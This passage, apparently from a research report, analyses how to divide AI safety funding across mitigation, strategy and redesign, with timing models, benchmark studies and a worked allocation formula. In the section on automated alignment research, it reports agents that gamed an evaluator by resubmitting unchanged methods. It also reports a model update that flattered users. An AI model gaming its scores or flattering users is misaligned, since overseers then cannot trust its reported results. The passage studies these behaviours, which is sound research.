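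Forecasts can also change faster than a research programme can finish. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, which raised the multiple from about 3 to 6.6. A funder who followed every update would start and cancel eight-year projects several times before any finished. It makes more sense to commit to a few slow projects for several years and adjust the timing of new grants.

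### When to do which kind of work

In a 2014 paper, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He argued that specific research done immediately might then have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. His reasons were that researchers might be working on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or that others might do the work anyway. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and attracting people, and leaving most research on specific risks until later.

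This advice depends heavily on the wait being long. Ord suggested that an extra hour spent attracting people to the cause could eventually produce a hundred hours of work. At 20% growth a year, that would take about 25 years, and after five years the hour would have produced only two and a half hours of work. He allowed for some early research, partly because a movement needs real results to attract people and gain academic respect.

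In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave another reason to prepare for early AI, even if it is unlikely. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on safety, but if it comes soon, only the people working now can help. He compared roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with it arriving in 20 to 70 years. He assumed that the chance of success added by an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work done before the deadline.

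If present work has no effect on how much others do later, the relative value of preparing for early arrival is

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L}=\frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

Here $S$ stands for soon and $L$ for later, $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is the total work it will receive. In estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median ratios were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, so preparing for early arrival was worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as preparing for later arrival.

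Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and each field keeps growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received. By the median estimate, the later case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so preparing for late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as preparing for early arrival. He thought the truth was between the two models, but the individual estimates varied so much that the direct-value formula could give anything from 0.12 to 153.

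The probabilities have changed since 2015. Even Ord, whose timelines are long by the standards of 2026, has a median of 2038, so he thinks arrival within 20 years is more likely than not. If the two cases were equally likely and the other ratios had stayed the same, both of Cotton-Barratt's models would favour preparing for early arrival, by factors of 15 and 3. The other ratios have probably changed too, since far more people now work on the early case.

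Neither paper calculates how fast to spend a fixed fund. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this with a single funder who controls all the money. Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra money raises it little at first, then much more, then little again.

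Cook and Corlouer tested median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, each with three levels of difficulty for safety. With a 2030 median, the best plan was to spend an average of 25–35% of the fund per year until 2030, with the highest rate when safety was hard. With a 2050 median, the best rate was roughly 5–15%. They estimated that funders were spending at most about 3%. In every case, about half of the money went to research and half to influence, although they caution that different assumptions about returns could easily change this.

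That balance gives some support to near-term strategy, which includes much of what they call influence. But their research category combines short-term mitigation and fundamental redesign, so the result doesn't show how to divide money between them. A foundation that controls only part of the field's money would also have to predict how other funders would respond to its choices.

The model's inputs are also weak. It has around 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes on each estimate, but sometimes no more than that. The starting fund of $4 billion relied partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. The model also doesn't allow spending to delay AGI, so it omits much of the reason for coordinated pacing.

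Cook and Corlouer guess that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. A long wait would give redesign more time, but on this guess it would also make much mitigation and technical preparation obsolete.

By 2026 Ord's main worry was that everyone would plan for AGI to arrive on the same date. He thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises his view that the risk of finishing too late might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half, and that a project with ten times the impact would easily make up for this. Ord recommends that different people specialise in different timeframes. For example, an official who could reach a powerful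 post in ten years would stay on that path while others prepare for AGI to arrive next year.

Fear of embarrassment can distort these choices in either direction, though it is not evidence about which project has the higher expected value. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that people would avoid preparing for early AI because the work would probably look like a waste of 20 years. Ord now sees people avoiding long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made the work obsolete.

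### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI systems will soon do safety research more cheaply than people, some of that research can wait. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI systems on such research, using ten known faults that included deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models did the research.

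For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the others before trying again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

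The score combined three to five safety tests, and a method had to improve the results on all of them to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a safety test the agents had never been told about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

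Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

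In a smaller experiment that was closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The score covered only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

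Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The main limitation is that every fault already had good tests, so the agents had a score to improve. They wouldn't have one for a fault nobody had noticed. Some serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

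*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it weren't trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. The systems could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then release a misaligned model believing it was safe. Automation could make this worse by producing more results than anyone can check.

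A funder who accepts both findings should spend less on people who devise training fixes for well-measured faults, because AI systems may soon do that work very cheaply. Finding new faults and building tests for them becomes more valuable, because automated researchers need those tests. For example, OpenAI's release tests didn't measure how much a 2025 update flattered users.

The case for postponing fundamental redesign is weaker. Suppose AI help halves the work left after the third year of an eight-year project, so that it takes five and a half years. With a yearly chance of 20%, the project's probability of finishing first rises from 17% to 29%. But AI that speeds up safety research may also speed up dangerous capabilities. If the yearly chance rises to 35% after the third year, the probability falls back to 17%. Ord thinks AI may accelerate capabilities more than alignment or governance,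 and Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect this: feedback on capabilities is easier to obtain.

### Whether research can succeed without a halt

Some research may be unlikely to finish in time, however much its budget grows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, argues that learning to shape the goals of advanced AI may take decades, while AI capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. The team therefore wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until researchers have reliable solutions, which could take decades.

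If the solutions take 25 years, research has a 0.4% chance of finishing first at a yearly chance of 20%, and a 36% chance at 4%. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of securing a halt after three years, and that the halt would last until the research was complete. The campaign would raise the chances of finishing first to about 2.9% and 39%. The gain is roughly 2.5 percentage points in both cases, but with short timelines it makes up most of the total chance of success.

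Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that no division of research effort can succeed unless development stops. The paper is more cautious and calls a substantive halt "likely necessary". It also lists about 400 technical and institutional research questions that could help under several political scenarios. The scenarios include a US government project to build superintelligence first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The team considers all three unacceptably dangerous.

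*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concedes that there isn't enough political will for a halt. For now, it proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means governments would need to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if they chose to. This would include monitoring large concentrations of computing power. The Off Switch is near-term strategy, and it could also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control may still support it.

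The strongest reason to doubt the argument is its estimate that solving the problem will take decades. If repeated correction or automated research solves it in five years, the research has a 33% chance of finishing in time, even with a 20% chance each year that it will be too late. A halt would still raise the odds, but success would no longer depend on it. The team also acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to stop AI development, and that a halt would delay the benefits of AI.

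Ord also favours a moratorium on superintelligence, and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one as the danger becomes easier to see. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union proved they were destroying bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that the United States and China could destroy matching amounts of computing power in a similar way. But he accepts that a moratorium could backfire if computing power accumulated while it was in force and many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race when it ended.

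## Where the three kinds of work compete and where they help each other

Ord suggests that different people prepare for different timeframes. Work on one timeframe takes little away from work on another if those people would never have worked on the same projects anyway, but it takes more if they draw on the same budgets, staff and time for political debate.

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, argued that work on current problems, such as algorithmic bias and privacy, competes little with work on the safety of much more advanced AI for funding, talent and media attention. The first group is mainly short-term mitigation, with some work on rules, while the second includes fundamental redesign and much of near-term strategy.

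### Money

Krakovna argued that the two groups had different donors, and described their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk cared specifically about advanced AI and were unlikely to pay for work that didn't carry over to it, so their grants took no money from work on present harms. The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme even supported some research on the economic and legal effects of current AI.

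The money and the number of donors have grown since then, but her argument doesn't help a donor who funds all three kinds of work from one budget. The clearest example is ARIA, which shifted support from redesign to resilience within the same £59 million programme when it turned Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity.

Competition can also be harder to see when budgets grow. If a foundation's budget doubles from $50 million to $100 million and its redesign grants rise from $10 million to $15 million, redesign gets more money but its share falls from 20% to 15%. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the foundation did with the other $45 million of the increase.

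### Skilled people

In 2018 Krakovna thought that advanced AI safety had drawn a negligible number of researchers away from other work. She argued that someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study algorithmic bias, while someone who cares most about the distant future is more likely to study superintelligence. The staff estimates for 2022 to 2025 fit this, since neither technical nor non-technical safety work shrank as the other grew.

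*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides indirect evidence on whether the same people work on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% of the 6,442 matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

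Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, compared with about 51% if the purely safety and purely ethics authors had paired up at random. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the group labels.

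Their warning that the link between the fields depends on a few people is less convincing. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities (the abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers). But the figure is still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers have many co-authors. The fields also overlap substantially, since 51% of the authors in the network matched keywords from both.

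The separation supports Krakovna's view that the two groups recruit different people. It is weaker evidence about the three kinds of work, because ethics and safety researchers both do mitigation, and co-authorship data don't show who changed jobs.

The three kinds of work probably compete most for engineers who can work on frontier models. A developer needs them to isolate its agents, an outside evaluator needs them to test that isolation, and a group like LawZero needs them to train a new kind of model. When OpenAI and Anthropic moved staff to safety and security in 2026, at least some came from work on capabilities, so mitigation could grow without taking people from other safety work, but a nonprofit with six engineers has no capabilities staff to move.

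### Computing power

The three kinds of work now need very different amounts of computing power. Krakovna didn't discuss this resource, which many safety researchers needed less of in 2018. Drafting a reporting rule takes almost none. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested trained small models for half an hour at a time, whereas LawZero called Nvidia's donated computing essential for testing its design at scale.

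Monitoring could crowd out a company's other safety research because it needs more computing power as agents are used more. Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 processors for safety and monitoring its agents takes 600 of them. If the number of agent runs grows by half, monitoring takes 900, leaving other safety researchers with 100 processors instead of 400. A developer can avoid this by taking the processors for monitoring from the monitored product's own allocation. OpenAI did something similar after July, when it used more computing power for monitoring and delayed its largest planned training run.

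### Political attention

Critics of existential-risk warnings often claim that these warnings draw attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this case, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms. According to this argument, the warnings distract by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI.

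Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of these steps. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

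They concede that some measures compete. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, while someone worried about extinction might expect that to achieve nothing. The examples they give stop in 2024, and one author works at the Future of Life Institute, which tries to reduce extreme risks from technology.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. This could happen even if no politician opposed action on those harms, because a committee that holds more hearings on runaway agents has fewer left for automated welfare decisions. Counting hearings and staff hours on each subject over several years would test this much better than a list of bills.

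### Public attention

Krakovna considered media coverage the one real problem. Alarmist articles about superintelligence had led some AI researchers to dismiss the subject, so she would have been happy for the media to drop it and cover existing systems instead. The media didn't drop it, and her reason has weakened because warnings about superintelligence now often come from leading researchers and the heads of AI companies.

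Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether coverage of existential risks makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

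Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of the existential-risk headlines. The last column is the adjusted P value. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
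| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

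One result suggests that the headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points, though the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and found no such effect. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

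*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, takes this result as support for a general presumption that claims of distraction are false. The experiments can't support so general a presumption, because participants could give every harm a high rating, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from being exposed to years of coverage.

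Campaigners have a separate reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigning about current chatbots may win more support for regulating future agents than campaigning about those agents directly.

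### Work that serves more than one purpose

Some technical methods help with both present and later systems. Krakovna cited interpretability and research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. She wanted more people to work on these for current systems while checking that the methods would scale. Roytburg and Miller add that ethics researchers could use interpretability to audit deployed algorithms for bias. Ethicists' experience of consulting affected communities could in turn help safety researchers decide whose values an AI system should follow.

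Funders with separate budgets can easily miss work that helps more than one area. Suppose a mitigation fund and a strategy fund each require 8 units of benefit per $1 million. Both would reject a $1 million interpretability tool that offers 6 units to mitigation and 5 to strategy, although its total of 11 exceeds the minimum. The funds should assess such proposals together and share the cost.

Institutions built for present AI can also help with later systems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, points out that disputes over present AI had already led legal scholars to learn how it works, and that rules for present AI create government jobs for people with technical training. Those people will still be there when more capable systems arrive. Laws can also remain applicable as technology changes if legislators word them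 generally, for example by requiring developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society, but such wording gives judges very little specific guidance.

When mitigation fails, the resulting incident can help near-term strategy. The break-in at Hugging Face gave California the grounds for its lawsuit and led the European Commission to question OpenAI. But this depends on someone detecting the failure and making it public. If a company doesn't share the alerts from its monitoring tool, the tool protects users but doesn't help anyone write better rules, so a funder might require grantees to share anonymised incident reports.

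Because of this overlap, some people think ordinary improvements make work on extreme scenarios unnecessary. In the version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, AI can only threaten humanity through human failings such as recklessness, poor design and weak regulation. Since people have good reasons to fix these anyway, they needn't put much effort into AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer that someone has to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The argument still gives a practical reason to start with repairs that would be worth making even if the extreme scenarios turned out to be impossible.

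### Safetywashing

One kind of safety work can harm another if people think it provides protection that it doesn't. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. They examined whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests that produce comparable scores) measured anything beyond how capable a model was.

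They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighting that captured most of the variation between the models. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

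| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

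For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore raise its scores on the first three safety benchmarks by training a larger model, so a funder who pays for a higher TruthfulQA score could be paying for something the developer would have done anyway. The correlations don't prove that the research behind these benchmarks made products arrive sooner, and a model with fewer misconceptions may be safer for some uses.

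Ren and colleagues came closer to showing that work on scalable oversight directly benefits products. Researchers often tested oversight methods on difficult question-answering datasets, and the methods tended to be repackaged ways of answering questions better. The term "scalable oversight" increasingly meant techniques for improving performance in mathematics.

The 2024 finding that more capable models were more sycophantic seems to have foreshadowed OpenAI's April 2025 update, which flattered users and was released without a test for sycophancy. Greater capability doesn't remove such faults, so work on mitigating them is less likely to duplicate ordinary product development.

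In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. So R-Judge can look like a capability test or not, depending on which score is used. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

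The benchmarks also disagreed about which models were safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it correctly labeled only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. It is a small model and may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't finish the tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and covered no models from 2026, so their rankings are less useful than the warning against relying on a single score.

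### Reassurance and the case for rules

A good safety score can also make rules seem less necessary. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks specified in advance. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most also counted passes and failures without considering severity, so a rude reply could lower a score as much as instructions for a weapon. Yu and colleagues warn that focusing on known risks can create unwarranted confidence.

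Neither this review nor the studies of safetywashing measured whether reassuring scores had changed a lawmaker's vote, so the harm to near-term strategy is plausible but unproven. Whoever divides the effort can still account for that possible harm. Suppose a law on incident reports would be worth 40 units and has a 30% chance of passing. If publicity about a new safeguard lowers that chance to 25%, the expected loss is 2 units, so the safeguard does good overall only if it is worth more than 2 units.

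Funders can reduce the problem by requiring grantees to publish what their tests leave out. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark include a section on its blind spots, and found that only about a third had documented any.

### Attempts to reconcile the camps

In a 2018 paper, Baum proposed replacing the dispute between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists" and "intellectualists". Societalists want AI to benefit society, whether they care most about present or future effects, while intellectualists develop AI for its own sake. Societalists could then work together on social norms among AI researchers, on technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and on policy.

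He recommended emphasising present issues in much of this work, because researchers and officials already care about them. Some of the people it attracted might later become concerned about future generations. If the norm of caring about society lasts, the others would still help, because AI that is now distant will eventually become a present issue for them. He compared this norm with those against slavery and racism, which have lasted even though they are far from universally observed.

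Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also called the divide a mistake, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They gave each side a reason to pay attention to the other. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could strongly affect the long term, and people working on immediate problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those looking further ahead. *Bridging the gap* asks for less agreement. It borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, one person might support incident reporting to protect today's users and another to get early warning of a loss of control.

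Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument against the labels also applies to these proposals. A plan to reconcile two camps could reinforce a division that doesn't match what people disagree about, such as how much weight to give to uncertain evidence.

More hostile critics doubt the other side's good faith. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Anyone who agrees with her has reason to fear that sharing a platform with those people would lend them credibility. A company could use warnings about existential risk cynically even if the public kept worrying about bias, so the evidence that such warnings don't distract people doesn't settle this objection.

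Baum's paper also contains a difficulty for his proposal. He notes that some people fight racial bias in criminal sentencing because they believe all lives count equally, while others start from the same principle and put that problem aside because far more people may live in the future. Both groups could agree to fund interpretability and incident reporting, but they would still disagree about whether to spend the last $1 million on correcting a biased sentencing tool or on research into formal guarantees.

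## Working out a split: a method with numbers

An allocator still has to decide where that last $1 million goes. A formula can show which judgements the decision depends on and how far each would have to change before the money should go elsewhere, but it can't settle a disagreement about values. The budgets and weights in the example below are illustrative.

### The rule

Any such formula needs an assumption about how quickly returns fall as a kind of work gets more money. A common one is that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of funding adds the same benefit. Going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million. Cotton-Barratt considers this a good first approximation for fields with many dissimilar problems, where people tend to take the best and cheapest opportunities first. For example, the number of newly approved drugs in the United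 States has followed a roughly straight line over time, while spending on finding them has grown exponentially.

Let $x_i$ be the total funding of kind $i$, and let its weight $a_i$ combine importance and tractability. The total benefit is

$$\sum_i a_i\ln x_i$$

One more unit of money for kind $i$ adds about $a_i/x_i$ to the total. If this figure were higher for one kind than for another, moving money to the higher one would raise the total, so in the best split it is the same for all three. That happens when funding is proportional to the weights. With weights of 0.4 for mitigation, 0.3 for strategy and 0.3 for redesign, the field as a whole should divide its money 40/30/30.

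Hardly anyone controls the whole field. A single funder adds an amount $x_i$ to a baseline $b_i$, so the next unit is worth about

$$\frac{a_i}{b_i+x_i}$$

and should go to whichever kind has the highest value at that point.

Engineers call this "water-filling", because water poured into a pool with an uneven floor fills the deepest part first and may leave the highest parts dry. *New Viewpoint and Algorithms for Water-Filling Solutions in Wireless Communications* (Xing, Jing and colleagues, 2018) proves the rule for a transmitter that divides power among radio channels. In the best allocation, every option that receives anything ends with the same marginal gain, and an option that receives nothing would have gained no more than that from its first unit. The proof works for any smooth curve of steadily falling returns, not only the logarithm.

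### The worked case

Suppose other people already spend 70 units on mitigation, 10 on strategy and 20 on redesign, and a funder has 20 units to add.

| | Mitigation | Strategy | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Baseline | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Value of the first unit | 0.0057 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Best addition | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| New total | 70 | 25 | 25 |
| Value of the next unit | 0.0057 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

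The first 10 units go to strategy, which brings it level with redesign at 20. The two have equal weights, so each gets 5 of the remaining 10.

A shortcut is to divide the new field total of 120 in proportion to the weights, which gives targets of 48, 36 and 36. Mitigation already has 70, so the funder leaves it out of the calculation and divides the remaining 50 units (the other two baselines plus the new money) equally between strategy and redesign.

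Mitigation gets nothing despite having the highest weight, because other people already pay for so much of it. This funder would give to mitigation only if it had more than 75 units.

A funder who copied the ideal split and gave 8, 6 and 6 would get 77% of the benefit of the best allocation. Giving all 20 units to strategy would get 96%. The funder would therefore gain much more from finding the right place for the first few units than from calculating the exact shares.

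The next table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Mitigation | Strategy | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Strategy's weight is 0.15 | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Strategy's weight is 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Strategy's baseline is 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Strategy gets some of the money whenever its weight is above 0.075, and all of it once its weight reaches 0.45. So people who disagree by a factor of two about the value of strategy can still agree to fund it.

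The last row is more worrying, because the middle category's share could be anywhere from 3% to 46% for the same set of papers. Weights have to follow the classification, so an allocator who moves evaluation from strategy to mitigation should move its importance weight along with its money. Otherwise the split will change only because evaluation was relabeled.

An allocator can multiply the weight of each kind of work by the chance that it will finish in time, and can raise the weight of any kind that helps the others.

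### Where the curve may be wrong

Cotton-Barratt warns that logarithmic returns fit less well at the beginning and end of a field's life. Returns may be higher than the formula implies in a very young field and lower in a very mature one. Redesign is probably the youngest of the three kinds of work, so the formula may undervalue it.

*Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) describes an alternative curve in which benefit grows with some root of funding. Its example is based on Holden Karnofsky's intuition that ten times the money might achieve only about twice as much. With that curve, the split in the worked case is still 0, 15 and 5. But if strategy's weight is 0.15, strategy gets 3.5 units instead of 6.7, so the choice of curve matters more when the weights differ.

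Returns can also rise before they fall. Suppose a redesign team needs at least 12 units to train a model at a useful scale, so 5 units alone would achieve nothing. The funder could give redesign 12 and strategy 8, but would do slightly better by giving all 20 to strategy. It might do better still by giving redesign 5 and finding a partner to fund the other 7.

### When success needs all three

Adding up benefits implies that a lot of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. Suppose instead that all three kinds must succeed, and that the chance of success in each is proportional to $x_i^{a_i}$. The overall chance is then the product of the three chances, and its logarithm is a constant plus the same sum as before, so the best split doesn't change as long as none of the chances is close to 100%.

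The answer can change if progress depends entirely on whichever kind of work has the least funding. If each kind needs the same total funding, the field should then spend a third on each, whatever the weights. In the worked case, the funder would still give 0, 15 and 5, even if strategy's weight fell to 0.03. Someone who saw little value in strategy for its own sake would still have to pay for it, because the other work would achieve nothing without it.

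The *three pillars* model falls between these extremes. It describes how to avoid deploying an unaligned system with human-level general intelligence. The pillars are technical alignment, careful deployment decisions, and coordination among the organisations that could deploy such a system. Success requires a total of about 100 points across the three. Scores of 33, 33 and 34 would be enough, as would 90, 5 and 5, but each pillar needs at least a little progress.

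Deployment decisions and coordination are both mostly near-term strategy, while technical alignment could include all three kinds of work, so the model does not justify giving each kind a third of the money. The pillars also affect one another. If researchers found a reliable way to read an AI system's intentions, a company could easily tell whether the system was safe to deploy, so the second pillar would need much less effort. The model assumes that deploying one unaligned system would be fatal. People who expect to survive early failures and learn from them can accept weaker pillars at first.

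Some protections are layered, so disaster happens only if all of them fail. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three such layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. Suppose the layers fail independently 10%, 50% and 20% of the time, which gives a 1% chance of disaster. Halving any one of these rates halves the risk, so the money should go to the layer whose failure rate is cheapest to halve.

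With the same numbers, the advice changes if every part has to work. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. Halving the 50% failure rate raises it to 54%, while halving the 10% rate raises it only to 38%. An allocator should therefore ask whether the projects are backups for one another or steps in a single plan.

### When the allocator is unsure of the weights

The benefit in the formula is proportional to the weights, so an allocator who is unsure of a weight can use its average. If strategy's weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.03, its average is 0.165, and the best split is 0, 7.7 and 12.3.

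It may be worth finding out more before spending the money. In this example, the funder could pay up to about 3.6 of its 20 units to learn which weight is right and still expect to do at least as well. Few studies would settle that question completely, but a large funder should probably spend more than a token amount on checking what its grants achieve.

Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, deals with disagreement differently, by looking for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many different views. He then chooses the most neglected ones relative to their potential benefit. His list includes independent testing, emergency plans, and working out now how an international slowdown would operate. This approach protects against backing a plan that turns out to be harmful, but it can exclude work that would be extremely valuable if one contested view were right,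 including much of fundamental redesign.

### Getting weights from experts

An allocator can ask a panel of experts to supply the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) did something close to this for AI security in *AI Security Priorities*. Five scoping interviews helped them draw up a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated the importance of each project. Seven other experts rated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts. The final list had 68 projects.

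They calculated cost-effectiveness as

$$\frac{\text{importance}}{\text{effort}\times(\text{existing efforts}+1)}$$

This closely resembles $a_i/(b_i+x_i)$, with importance divided by effort as the weight and existing efforts as the baseline.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
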